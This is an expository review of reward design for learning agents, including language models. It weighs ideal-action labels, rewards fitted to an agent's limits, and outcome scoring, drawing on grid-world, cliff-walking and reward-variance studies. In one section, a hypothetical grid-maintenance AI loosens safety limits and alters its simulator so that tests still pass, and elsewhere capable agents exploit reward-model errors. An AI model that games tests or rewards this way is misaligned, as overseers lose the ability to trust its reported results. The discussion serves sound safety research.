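Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a similar gap between theory and training in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. Agents usually need a bonus for exploring, but such bonuses can distract them from the real goal. Three existing methods adjust the bonus so that the best policy stays the best, but none did better than the unadjusted bonus. A new method, which adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, did do better. These bonuses rewarded novelty, not ideal play, so this is only indirect evidence about ideal marks. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a guarantee about the best policy also applies to the policy that training will find.

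### When the marks are themselves learned

Nobody can write down exact ideal advantages for a complicated task, so a model has to learn them from labelers' choices. This introduces an error that cannot be detected from the comparisons. When the clips in each pair are equally long, adding a constant to the score of every step changes none of the Bradley–Terry formula's predictions. But it can change what the agent learns if some attempts have more steps than others. Suppose every learned score is 3 points too high. Playing safe takes one step, so its total rises from −10 to −7. Gambling takes two steps, so its total rises from −12 to −6, and the clumsy agent now gambles because that total is higher.

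Knox and colleagues studied this error in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that used learned marks as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest mark. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking for loops. An agent that uses marks as rewards will never finish the task if it can return to where it was with a net gain in marks, and will always finish if every loop loses marks, even when carrying on would be better.

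The researchers also tested a partial remedy: including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns nothing. This moved the best mark in each situation closer to 0, its correct value, and improved the agents that used the marks as rewards. It did not remove all of the bias, and Knox and colleagues caution against relying on it, especially since developers use this kind of training to make language models safe. However, in a separate test on 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned marks than from the true reward. Imperfect ideal marks can evidently still be useful, at least in tasks this small.

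### Labels that outlast the model

Ideal marks have a practical attraction too. Labels take time and effort to collect, and the agent that a labeler has in mind may soon be obsolete. None of the ideal marks in the gamble depends on the agent's error rate, so the same marks can train agents of any skill:

| Agent's error rate | Average return from gambling | Total ideal marks for gambling | Total ideal marks for playing safe |
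|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | −12 | −10 |
| 40% | +2 | −8 | −10 |
| 20% | +6 | −4 | −10 |
| 0% | +10 | 0 | −10 |

A labeler who fits the feedback to the first agent would mark playing safe as better. That label is wrong for the other three agents, and training the one with a 20% error rate on it would lower that agent's score by an average of 6 points per attempt. The better agent may even be the same model as the first, after more practice.

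However, old labels cover only what earlier agents did. A more capable agent will reach situations that no labeler has seen, where training has to rely on a reward model's predictions. The model's errors may also do more damage, because a capable agent is better at finding and exploiting them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this worry into a theorem. A designer has preferences over outcomes and gives the agent a reward that only approximates them. The designer fixes this reward in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and maximises it. By "catastrophe" they mean a result below a safety threshold. That threshold lies somewhere between what an untrained agent would achieve, which is useless but harmless, and what a highly capable agent would bring about by pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above it, the reward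 must contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily reached outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the score from pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal scores 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward then needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

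A large set of comparisons could supply that much, so the theorem is alarming only if the true figures are far more extreme. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, giving the example of an AI that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about one outcome's value from the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. Real reward models are probably somewhere in between, and how well they generalise may matter more than the number of bits.

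The same paper proves that a flawed reward can help a sufficiently constrained agent. There is always some reward and some strength of constraint with which the agent does better than an untrained one, however little information the designer supplies. "Constrained" here means that the agent is penalised for departing from its starting behaviour, as language models often are in training, not that it has a small network or poor motor control. The theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, so the reward a designer actually has may not be one that helps.

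The paper's example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent might fix a few bugs, but a strong one could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce outages but raise the risk of a serious blackout. In experiments in 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt had already found that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one.

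All this is a warning against carrying feedback over from weak agents to strong ones, and it applies to ideal marks as well as fitted ones. The theorem is about unknown flaws in a fixed reward, which ideal marks also have, and by the advantage-sum identity, an agent trained to maximise its total ideal marks is trained to pursue outcomes. Fitted marks are wrong for a stronger agent by design, but that flaw is usually known, and in the gamble it only makes the agent too cautious.

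Marklund and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to keep updating the reward as the designer watches the agent act. A developer who does this has to collect new labels for each generation of models anyway, and could fit them to the new model's abilities at the same time. Being able to reuse labels for ideal behaviour is therefore a weaker reason to prefer them between generations than within a single training run, where the agent may improve faster than anyone can relabel.

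### Leaving the agent's abilities out of it

Labelling ideal behaviour does not require an estimate of the agent's error rate, which a labeler who fits marks to the agent may misjudge. The labeler describes good behaviour, and training shows how much of it the agent can manage.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides a principled basis for this division of labour. It defines a goal as a preference between histories, meaning records of what happened, without reference to the environment. The environment and the agent's behaviour then determine which histories are likely. If the goal belongs to a designer, the designer's task is to express the preference and the agent's task is to work out how to satisfy it. If the goal already specified the right action in every situation, the agent would only have to follow it.

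But this is a better argument for scoring outcomes than for marking ideal steps. A preference between histories is a judgment about which results are better, and a labeler can express it by grading finished attempts. An ideal advantage also depends on what a flawless agent would achieve from each point, so the labeler has to predict an imaginary agent instead of the actual learner, which may be harder. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. To give ideal marks to the steps of that research, the designer would need to know a good deal about which approaches would lead to a cure.

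Ideal marks can also leave out part of what the designer wants. Bowling and colleagues prove that rewards can express a designer's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms. Goals such as "get as much of this as possible while keeping that within a limit" can violate these axioms. Suppose the owner of the agent in the gamble will accept a loss in at most 10% of attempts. A flawless agent never loses, so marks based on its behaviour don't reflect the limit. An agent with a 20% error rate totals −4 by gambling and −10 by playing safe, so it scores best by gambling every time. It then loses in 20% of attempts, twice the owner's limit. The best it can do within the limit is to gamble half the time, for an average return of 3. To recommend that, a labeller would have to know how often this agent fails.

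## The case for fitting feedback to what the agent can do

If good feedback depends on how often the agent fails, a designer could take the agent as it is and choose whatever feedback makes it do best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mathematical version of this idea that Singh, Lewis and Andrew Barto first presented in 2009. Now known as the optimal reward problem, it separates two rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. The designer's reward, or true reward, measures how well the agent has done. The agent's reward is the one the agent tries to collect, and the designer can set it to anything that helps:

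best agent reward = the R that maximises E[U(h)], where h is what happens when an agent pursues R

Here U is the designer's return, and E is an average over everything that might happen. The designer's own reward is normally one of the candidates for R, so the best candidate does at least as well as that reward.

The clumsy agent in the safe-or-risky gamble averages −1 under the true reward and −2 under ideal marks when it looks only one step ahead. If the designer gives it 1 point for playing safe, it plays safe and returns 0, the best it can do. The point has no value to the designer, who gives it only for its effect on this agent.

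Evolution offers a parallel. Reproductive success corresponds to the designer's reward, while pleasure and fear correspond to the agent's. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, cites an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about people who fear a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and someone who learns from experience which ones are dangerous may die in the process. A general fear of snakes makes up for this weakness.

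### When the best reward reverses the designer's ranking

Sorg gives an example in which a fitted reward directly contradicts what the designer believes. An agent lives on a small grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

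Sorg searched for the best reward function for agents with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes under 12,000 steps, the best function gave a small reward for eating worms and none for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it, and the best function gave a large reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, it rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait.

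Agents whose rewards kept the designer's ranking did not gain from fishing until their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Even then, agents with fitted rewards finished about 450 points ahead. Agents that made more random moves also switched to fishing later, because they often ate the worm on the way to the pond.

This example makes a stronger case for fitted feedback than the usual one, in which the labeler tells a weak agent to avoid something too hard for it. The agent with a 30,000-step life can learn to fish under either reward, but it learns soon enough to benefit only if the reward exaggerates how bad worms are. A fitted reward can also go out of date quickly. An agent given the reward fitted to a 25,000-step life settles at the worms and earns 0.04 a step from then on, however long it lives.

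### Which limits a fitted reward can help with

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compare what a designer can achieve with a limited agent and with an unlimited one. A limited agent that pursues the true reward falls short of an unlimited one. They conjecture that a reward fitted to the agent's limits will often close part of this gap. A fitted reward cannot improve the unlimited agent, which already gets the highest possible return by pursuing the true reward.

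By the same reasoning, some limited agents don't benefit from a different reward either. If an agent reliably finds the best policy it can carry out, the true reward leads it to that policy, and a different reward can do no better and may do worse. The clumsy gambler needs no special reward if it makes enough attempts of its own, because it learns from its losses to play safe. Fitted rewards help when the agent's limits also impair its search for a good policy, because it plans too few steps ahead, misunderstands its surroundings or runs out of time to learn.

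Sorg and colleagues tested five such agents. The first is a bird in a 3-by-3 grid, where walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. From some squares, the bird must plan eight moves ahead to foresee eating the worm. If it plans fewer moves ahead, it has no basis for choosing one move over another.

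The fitted reward added a bonus for novelty:

agent's reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same square. Repeating a move after one step earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9b. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best a and b, then compared the result with the true reward over 200,000 steps.

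At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because a bird that does not plan moves at random. At depth 8 and above, the true reward already produced ideal behaviour. At the depths in between, the fitted reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two moves further ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to follow the same pattern with other limits, peaking at intermediate ability and vanishing for agents that are either incapable of the task or already good enough at it.

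### A bird that cannot see the worm

In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when it was on the same square. It also had no memory of where it had looked, and it treated what it saw at each moment as a full description of its situation. The unbounded agent used for comparison kept track of which corridors it had checked.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
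|---|---|---|
| Poor vision, true reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random action | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Poor vision, fitted reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the true reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh and colleagues, who report a version of the same experiment, explain that once the bird has found a worm somewhere, its model predicts food there again, so it keeps going back and never looks elsewhere. Its ability to plan makes things worse because its plans rely on this false prediction.

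The best fitted reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating. This made the bird search the corridors in turn, even though its model still predicted worms in the wrong places. The bird reached about 65% of the unbounded agent's score.

In two further experiments, the agent had a faulty model of one part of its world. In the first, it could not tell apart two squares in a dark room, and it kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other side. In the second, a fan almost always blew the agent back, but it kept trying to push past. The fitted reward penalised places where the agent's predictions had often been wrong, so the agent took the long way round. Its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step in the dark room and from 0.0335 to 0.0806 in the wind. The best possible scores for an agent that avoided those places were 0.0903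 and 0.0826.

Sorg and colleagues then swapped the two fitted rewards. The agent scored 0.0782 in the wind with the dark-room reward and 0.0896 in the dark room with the wind reward. Both rewards worked in either environment because they compensated for the same weakness in the same agent. A fitted reward may therefore transfer better between tasks than between agents.

The researchers designed all four of these worlds to expose a particular weakness. The fifth experiment used a standard test problem, in which an agent must swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. A bonus for height sped up learning at every setting except the one where the agent's picture of the arm was too coarse for it to use the bonus.

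### What these experiments leave open

All five experiments compare a fitted reward with the true reward, which increases with worms eaten or decreases with time taken. None tests ideal-based feedback. In the planning experiment, exact ideal marks would have worked perfectly, because a bird that sees one move ahead could choose the move with the best mark. But the designer would have to solve the task first to supply those marks, whereas the novelty bonus requires only a rough idea of the bird's weakness.

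Ideal marks are harder to defend when the bird has poor vision. A bird that can see the worm flies straight to it, so marks based on its behaviour would not teach a bird with poor vision how to search. They would also seem arbitrary to that bird, since the same move would earn a good or bad mark depending on the position of a worm it cannot see.

Singh and colleagues make a similar objection to the shaping rewards described earlier, which leave the ideal policy unchanged. They argue that this guarantee is of limited use to an agent that can never reach the ideal policy. Shaping also preserves the ranking of limited policies, which is a stronger guarantee, but it helps only if the agent can find the policies at the top of the ranking. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that for policy-gradient methods, which are among the most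 common ways to train an agent, shaping does not change the average update and may make individual updates noisier.

Gupta and colleagues instead use a learned reward. An inner process trains the agent on a mixture of the true reward and the designer's hints. An outer process then adjusts the mixture according to how well the trained agent scores on the true reward, and it can reduce the weight of a misleading hint to zero. Gupta and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible reward can cancel a known error in the usual policy-gradient formula.

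### The cost of finding a fitted reward

Searching for a fitted reward can take a lot of computing power. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards on simulated agents in one experiment. A designer with that much computing power might get better results by giving the agent more time to plan.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) compared two agents with the same computing time per decision. One spent all of it planning with the true reward, while the other planned less and spent the rest improving its own reward. In a small food-gathering task, the second agent did better when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that limit, the first agent could plan far enough ahead with the true reward to do better.

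The experiments also included the board game Othello, played against a fixed opponent. With the same planning settings, an agent that learned its reward could take almost twice as long per move as one that didn't. But when both agents had the same amount of time, the one that learned its reward won more often. This is better evidence than the grid-world results, because Othello wasn't designed to favor fitted rewards.

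Feedback is harder to fit to an agent that keeps changing. In a simulated taxi task, one method of choosing rewards worked well when the taxi had an accurate model of its world, but poorly when the taxi was still learning that model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the changes in the taxi's behaviour may have led the method to choose poor rewards.

One remedy is to keep refitting the reward as the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through a case in which the learner starts by choosing at random among several actions. The first reward penalises only the worst action and treats all the others equally. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the next reward also penalises the second worst. A mediocre action thus gets the same reward as the best action at first and a penalty later.

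This work is hard to apply to human feedback mainly because the optimal reward problem assumes the true reward is known. A computer can try thousands of rewards and count how many worms the agent eats under each one. Developers use human labelers mainly for tasks where nobody can write down the true reward, so there may be nothing to count. The labelers must then use their judgement to fit their feedback to the agent, and that judgement depends on what they believe about the agent.

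### Preferences that depend on beliefs about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues build these beliefs into the formula for comparisons, in place of partial return or regret. In the belief-based model, a labeler imagines how this agent will behave afterwards and judges each action on that basis:

P(A over B) = σ(α × [sum of A's believed advantages − sum of B's believed advantages])

The sums discount later steps as usual. α measures how consistent the labeler is, and a very large α means that the labeler always picks the option that looks better. A believed advantage is defined like any other advantage, except that it uses the policy the labeler imagines.

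Suppose a labeler compares the gamble's two opening moves and believes the agent will get the follow-up wrong with probability q. The risky move then looks better by 10 − 20q. With α at 1, a labeler who imagines a flawless agent almost always picks the risky move. A labeler who puts q at 40% picks it 88% of the time, and one who puts q at 60% picks it 12% of the time.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises a related problem about past rather than future behaviour. Regret-based training usually assumes that an ideal policy produced the behaviour it learns from. If the gamble fails because the agent was clumsy, such training may attribute the loss to chance. The paper therefore argues that the training needs to account for which policy was acting. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to text generation, where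 this confusion does not arise.

Dandekar and colleagues define a labeler's belief as ideal if, for a fixed set of comparisons, it produces labels that lead to a trained policy at least as good as any other labelling would. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark and do not propose that anyone calculate it.

This definition allows many different ideal beliefs. If a gambler is bound to err 60% of the time, a fully consistent labeler gives the right label as long as they believe the error rate is above 50%. A labeler who expects the gambler to err every time is wrong but still gives the best possible feedback.

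### How much can a wrong belief cost?

Dandekar and colleagues offer a theorem that limits the damage. Suppose a labeler's belief differs from an ideal one by δ in the value of a single action. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 1 point could lower the agent's total discounted reward by at most 10 points. The theorem assumes that the labeler compares single steps and is fully consistent, and that training produces a policy that matches every label. It also assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate choice for each situation.

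The proof begins with the fact that such a policy takes whichever action the labeler values most in each situation. An error about one action can therefore change what the agent does only in that situation. The performance difference lemma, which also lies behind the advantage-sum identity, gives the cost of the change:

loss = d(s) / (1 − γ) × [Q(s, best action) − Q(s, chosen action)]

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in situation s, and Q measures values under the best achievable policy. An error of δ can reverse the order of two actions only if their values are within δ of each other. The bracket is therefore at most δ, and the bound follows because d(s) is at most 1.

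The step about the bracket has a gap because the theorem measures δ from the values in the ideal belief, while the bracket contains the values of the trained policy. These can be very different, because a belief counts as ideal if it leads to the right labels, even if it is wrong about the agent. When several beliefs qualify, the theorem uses the one closest to the labeler's, which makes δ as small as possible.

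The gamble is a counterexample. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the labeler compares both the opening moves and the follow-ups. The right follow-up is obvious, so the trained agent always chooses it, and the best achievable return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the labeler expects the agent to choose the wrong follow-up 51% of the time. The labeler therefore values the gamble at 0.9 × (4.9 − 5.1) = −0.18 and prefers the safe move, so the trained agent gets a return of 0.

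Believing the error rate was anywhere below 50% would have produced the right label, so the nearest ideal belief is just under 50%, and δ is barely more than 0.18. The theorem limits the loss to about 1.8, but the loss is 9.

The proof works if δ measures the labeler's distance from the values of the best achievable policy. In this example, that makes δ 9.18 and the bound 91.8, which is true but too loose to be much use. Defining δ this way also changes what the theorem recommends. If the comparisons cover every choice, a tabular policy can learn every right answer, so the best achievable policy is the ideal one and the labeler should assume a flawless agent. Dandekar and colleagues note that this is the right belief when labels are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can represent any policy.

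The theorem therefore leaves out the limits that make fitted feedback attractive. A small network has no separate entry for each situation, so a label that changes its behaviour in one situation may also change it in others. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not apply directly in this case and leave a bound for it to future work.

They also extend the theorem to several misjudged actions by replacing δ with the largest of the errors. This needs a correction when a labeler misjudges two actions in the same situation. Suppose the better action is worth 5 and the worse one 3.2, and the labeler values them at 4 and 4.2. Each error is only 1 point, but the agent loses 1.8 every time it makes the choice. The general bound therefore needs a factor of 2. (It can do without the factor if the benchmark is a flawless agent, because doubts about an agent's later choices can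 only lower the value of an action.)

Even a correct bound would show only that a small error cannot do great harm, not that feedback gets steadily worse as beliefs get less accurate. In the gamble with 60% errors, a labeler who expects 95% gives the right label, while one who expects 49% gives the wrong one, even though 49% is closer to the true rate.

### Testing beliefs in a grid world

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with agents that had a real limit. The agents moved at random some fraction of the time, and training could not reduce this noise. Each agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 200 points. Two cliff squares, each with a 200-point penalty, lay on the straight line between the start and the goal. A short detour passed close to the cliffs, and a longer one stayed clear of them.

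Simulated labelers compared 100 random journeys. Each labeler assumed a noise level and expected the agent to do as well as possible at that level. The table shows the average return after training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Noise the labeler assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** ± 0.05 | **3.11** ± 0.15 | −4.07 ± 0.21 | −8.45 ± 0.26 |
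| 0.1 | 3.49 ± 0.07 | 1.47 ± 0.17 | −4.92 ± 0.22 | −10.91 ± 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | −0.88 ± 0.14 | **−3.70** ± 0.19 | −8.18 ± 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.11 | −4.14 ± 0.22 | **−7.36** ± 0.25 |

When the true noise was 0, 0.3 or 0.5, agents did best if labelers' beliefs about the noise were accurate. Dandekar and colleagues explain that labelers who assumed too little noise taught the two noisier agents to walk too close to the cliffs. But accurate beliefs beat assuming a flawless agent by only 0.37 points at a noise of 0.3 and 1.09 points at 0.5.

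The agent with a noise of 0.1 scored 3.11 when the labeler assumed it had no noise, but only 1.47 when the labeler assumed the correct noise level. By the paper's definition, the best of these four beliefs for this agent is therefore a false one. Averaged over the four agents, the score was −0.37 when labelers always assumed no noise, slightly better than the −0.42 when they were always right.

Labelers who underestimated the agent's noise sometimes did worse than those who ignored it. When the true noise was 0.5, assuming 0.1 gave −10.91 and assuming none gave −8.45. When the true noise was 0.3, assuming 0.1 gave −4.92 and assuming none gave −4.07. Dandekar and colleagues do not comment on this. It looks like the harm from partial correction that the theorem of the second best would lead one to expect, but the evidence is thin because all the results come from one grid and one training method.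 Partial correction also cannot explain why, for the agent with no noise, a labeler who assumed 0.5 did better than one who assumed 0.3.

The training method matters for a different reason as well. It learned a policy directly from the comparisons, without letting the agent practise and count its own falls. The advantage-sum identity protects a limited agent only when training adds up the marks over the agent's own attempts, so this experiment does not test ideal-based feedback under the conditions that favour it. It does suggest that a developer who trains directly on comparisons has more reason to care what labelers believe. (Their beliefs do affect their choices, as the same paper's human study found.)

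### Evidence from language models

Two studies of language models support fitting feedback to the model, though neither asked labelers to change their standard of good behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a language model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from less accurate ones. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model currently writes. Such small differences provide only a weak training signal, even if the scores rank every answer correctly. The spread of scores depends on the answers being scored, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another.

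The less accurate reward models were better only for a while. With longer training, true performance levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. As with the worms and fish, the best reward depended on how long the agent had to learn.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on very difficult comparisons made models worse, even though the labels were correct. In tests on models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models benefited from a higher share of difficult examples. The remedy was to leave out comparisons too hard for the model, without changing any labels. This avoids one drawback of fitted marks, since a developer can put the difficult comparisons back when training a larger model that can learn from them.

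## The case for scoring outcomes and leaving the rest to training

Leaving out comparisons that are too hard for an agent still requires someone to judge which ones are too hard. Labelers have to imagine a flawless agent if they mark ideal behaviour, or the real agent if they adjust their marks to its limits. Scoring outcomes requires only the true result of what the agent does.

The argument for this approach is almost a definition. Write Π for the set of policies that the agent can reach, and J(π) for the average true result when it follows policy π. Then

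best achievable policy = the π that maximises J(π), over all π in Π

If the score is the true result, the policy with the highest average score, J, is the best one the agent can reach. Economists would call it "second best" only because the ideal policy is out of reach. Nobody has to list the agent's weaknesses, because J already includes the effects of its mistakes. For example, a worn gripper lowers the scores of plans that need a firm grip, but not the scores of other plans.

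The scores also reflect changes in the agent's ability. If practice brings the clumsy gambler's error rate below 50%, the same scoring rule starts to favour taking the risk, without anyone having to relabel anything. However, the agent must still gamble now and then to benefit from this.

### Walking beside a cliff

Besides true scores, training needs a learning rule that accounts for the agent's own later mistakes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto show this in *Q-learning*, a textbook section that compares two learning rules given the same rewards.

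An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17. During training, the agent makes the move it rates highest 90% of the time and picks one of the four moves at random the other 10% (an exploration rate of ε = 0.1), so each of the other three moves has a 2.5% chance.

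Both rules keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and adjust it after every step. Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next situation s′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The other rule, SARSA, uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. There is no discounting in this task, so γ is 1.

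Consider a square beside the cliff, five steps from the goal. With perfect play afterwards, the best move there is worth −5. Two harmless wrong moves are worth −7 each, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113, which is the penalty plus a fresh 13-step journey. Q-learning values the square at −5. SARSA averages over what the agent will really do:

0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −7.8

The difference is 2.8 points for one square, and the path passes ten such squares. The detour lowers the score by only 4 points, so SARSA learns the detour, while Q-learning learns the edge path.

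Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that never slips, but this agent sometimes does. On the edge path, one wrong move from any of 11 squares (including the start) leads off the cliff, so about a quarter of crossings end in a fall. In Sutton and Barto's results, Q-learning collects less reward per attempt than SARSA during training, even though it has learned the better path. *On-Policy Learning*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, makes the general point that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous where large penalties are possible.

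If exploration gradually fades to nothing, both methods end up on the edge path. The detour therefore makes sense only if the random moves continue. If they happen only during training, an agent that keeps taking the detour afterwards loses 4 points per trip. But a language model that still picks its words partly at random after training should plan for its own random mistakes.

If a faulty motor sometimes moves the agent down when it chooses to go right, both rules attribute the fall to choosing right, and the agent learns to keep away from the edge under either rule. Q-learning fails to account for a slip only when it records the slip as a choice of some other move.

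### When training misses the best reachable policy

The main objection to outcome scoring is that the best reachable policy is of little use if training does not find it. Q-learning can fail to find it when the agent's capacity is limited. *ConQUR* (2020) describes an example from Lu and colleagues in which the agent's simple formula for estimating values cannot produce the ideal policy. The best policy it can produce has a value of 0.5, but Q-learning learns one with a value of 0.3 because its updates rely on good later choices that the formula cannot combine with the earlier ones.

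Policy-gradient methods avoid that particular error. They adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the average score of its own attempts. But small improvements can lead to a dead end. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice and cannot remember its first choice, so it has the same probability θ of going right each time. Two rights earn 10, two lefts earn 6 and one of each earns nothing:

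average score = 10θ² + 6(1 − θ)²

This falls until θ reaches 0.375 and rises afterwards. An agent that starts at 0.3 therefore improves by going left more often, and finishes with 6 when it could have had 10. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) contains a similar case, in which the agent must act the same way in two situations and training can get stuck at a bad policy even though an ideal one is available.

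According to *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), policy gradient leads an agent with no such restriction to the ideal policy, as long as training starts from a wide enough range of situations. Guarantees also exist for restricted agents, but they usually assume more than an ability to come close to ideal behaviour, so they are least useful for the agents whose limits matter most.

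The gamble can go wrong in another way, because an agent may give up on a skill before learning it. Suppose the agent starts by gambling half the time, and training can change both its willingness to gamble and its error rate. Each update follows the exact slope of the average return, with both quantities on a log-odds scale, as they would be in the output of a simple network. While the error rate is above 50%, training discourages the gamble and improves the follow-up at the same time. The result depends on which change happens faster:

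| Error rate at the start | How often the agent still gambles once its error rate falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 95% | 0.05% |

The first agent is barely deterred from gambling and goes on to master the gamble, which is then worth 10. The last agent gambles only about once in 1,900 attempts by the time gambling would break even. It gets so little practice that a training run of ordinary length would probably leave it playing safe, even though every score along the way was correct.

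### Accurate scores can teach slowly

Noam Razin and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why even a perfectly accurate scorer can be a slow teacher. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a language model currently gives to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

If the model gives two answers equally often and they score 1 and 0, the variance of the scores is 0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank the answers the same way, but the variance drops to 0.000025.

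Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises the minimum time tenfold. The result covers the true reward as well as the score used in training. Low variance flattens the slope that training climbs, and also prevents it from steepening quickly. *MMR1* (2025) supplies a bound in the other direction for a basic policy-gradient method, proving that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

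Two further theorems cover a simplified language model that stores a separate probability for every possible answer. For any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but makes training fast. The second gives one good answer a high score and all the others low scores, in almost any order. Training speed then depends on how often the language model already produces the good answer.

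The other theorem shows that a reward model can suit one language model and not another. Suppose answers X and Y are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to X and another only to Y. A language model that sometimes writes X but almost never writes Y learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a language model with the opposite habits, even if the two language models start out equally good.

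To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. The table shows three of these, along with the true reward and a version of it with smaller differences between scores.

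| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

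The version with smaller differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward sources, so the exact figures mean little.

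The slow teacher was also rather artificial. It was the true reward divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, so those prompts gave almost no training signal. Other factors and proportions gave similar results. The unaltered true reward is a fairer test of outcome scoring, and it too did worse than a learned reward model for the first couple of passes. Since the learned models' advantage fades with longer training, this is mainly a problem for agents that have little time to learn.

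A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models to train several language models, and the reward model that worked best varied from one language model to the next. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance every time. It produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance helps only if the scores are reasonably accurate.

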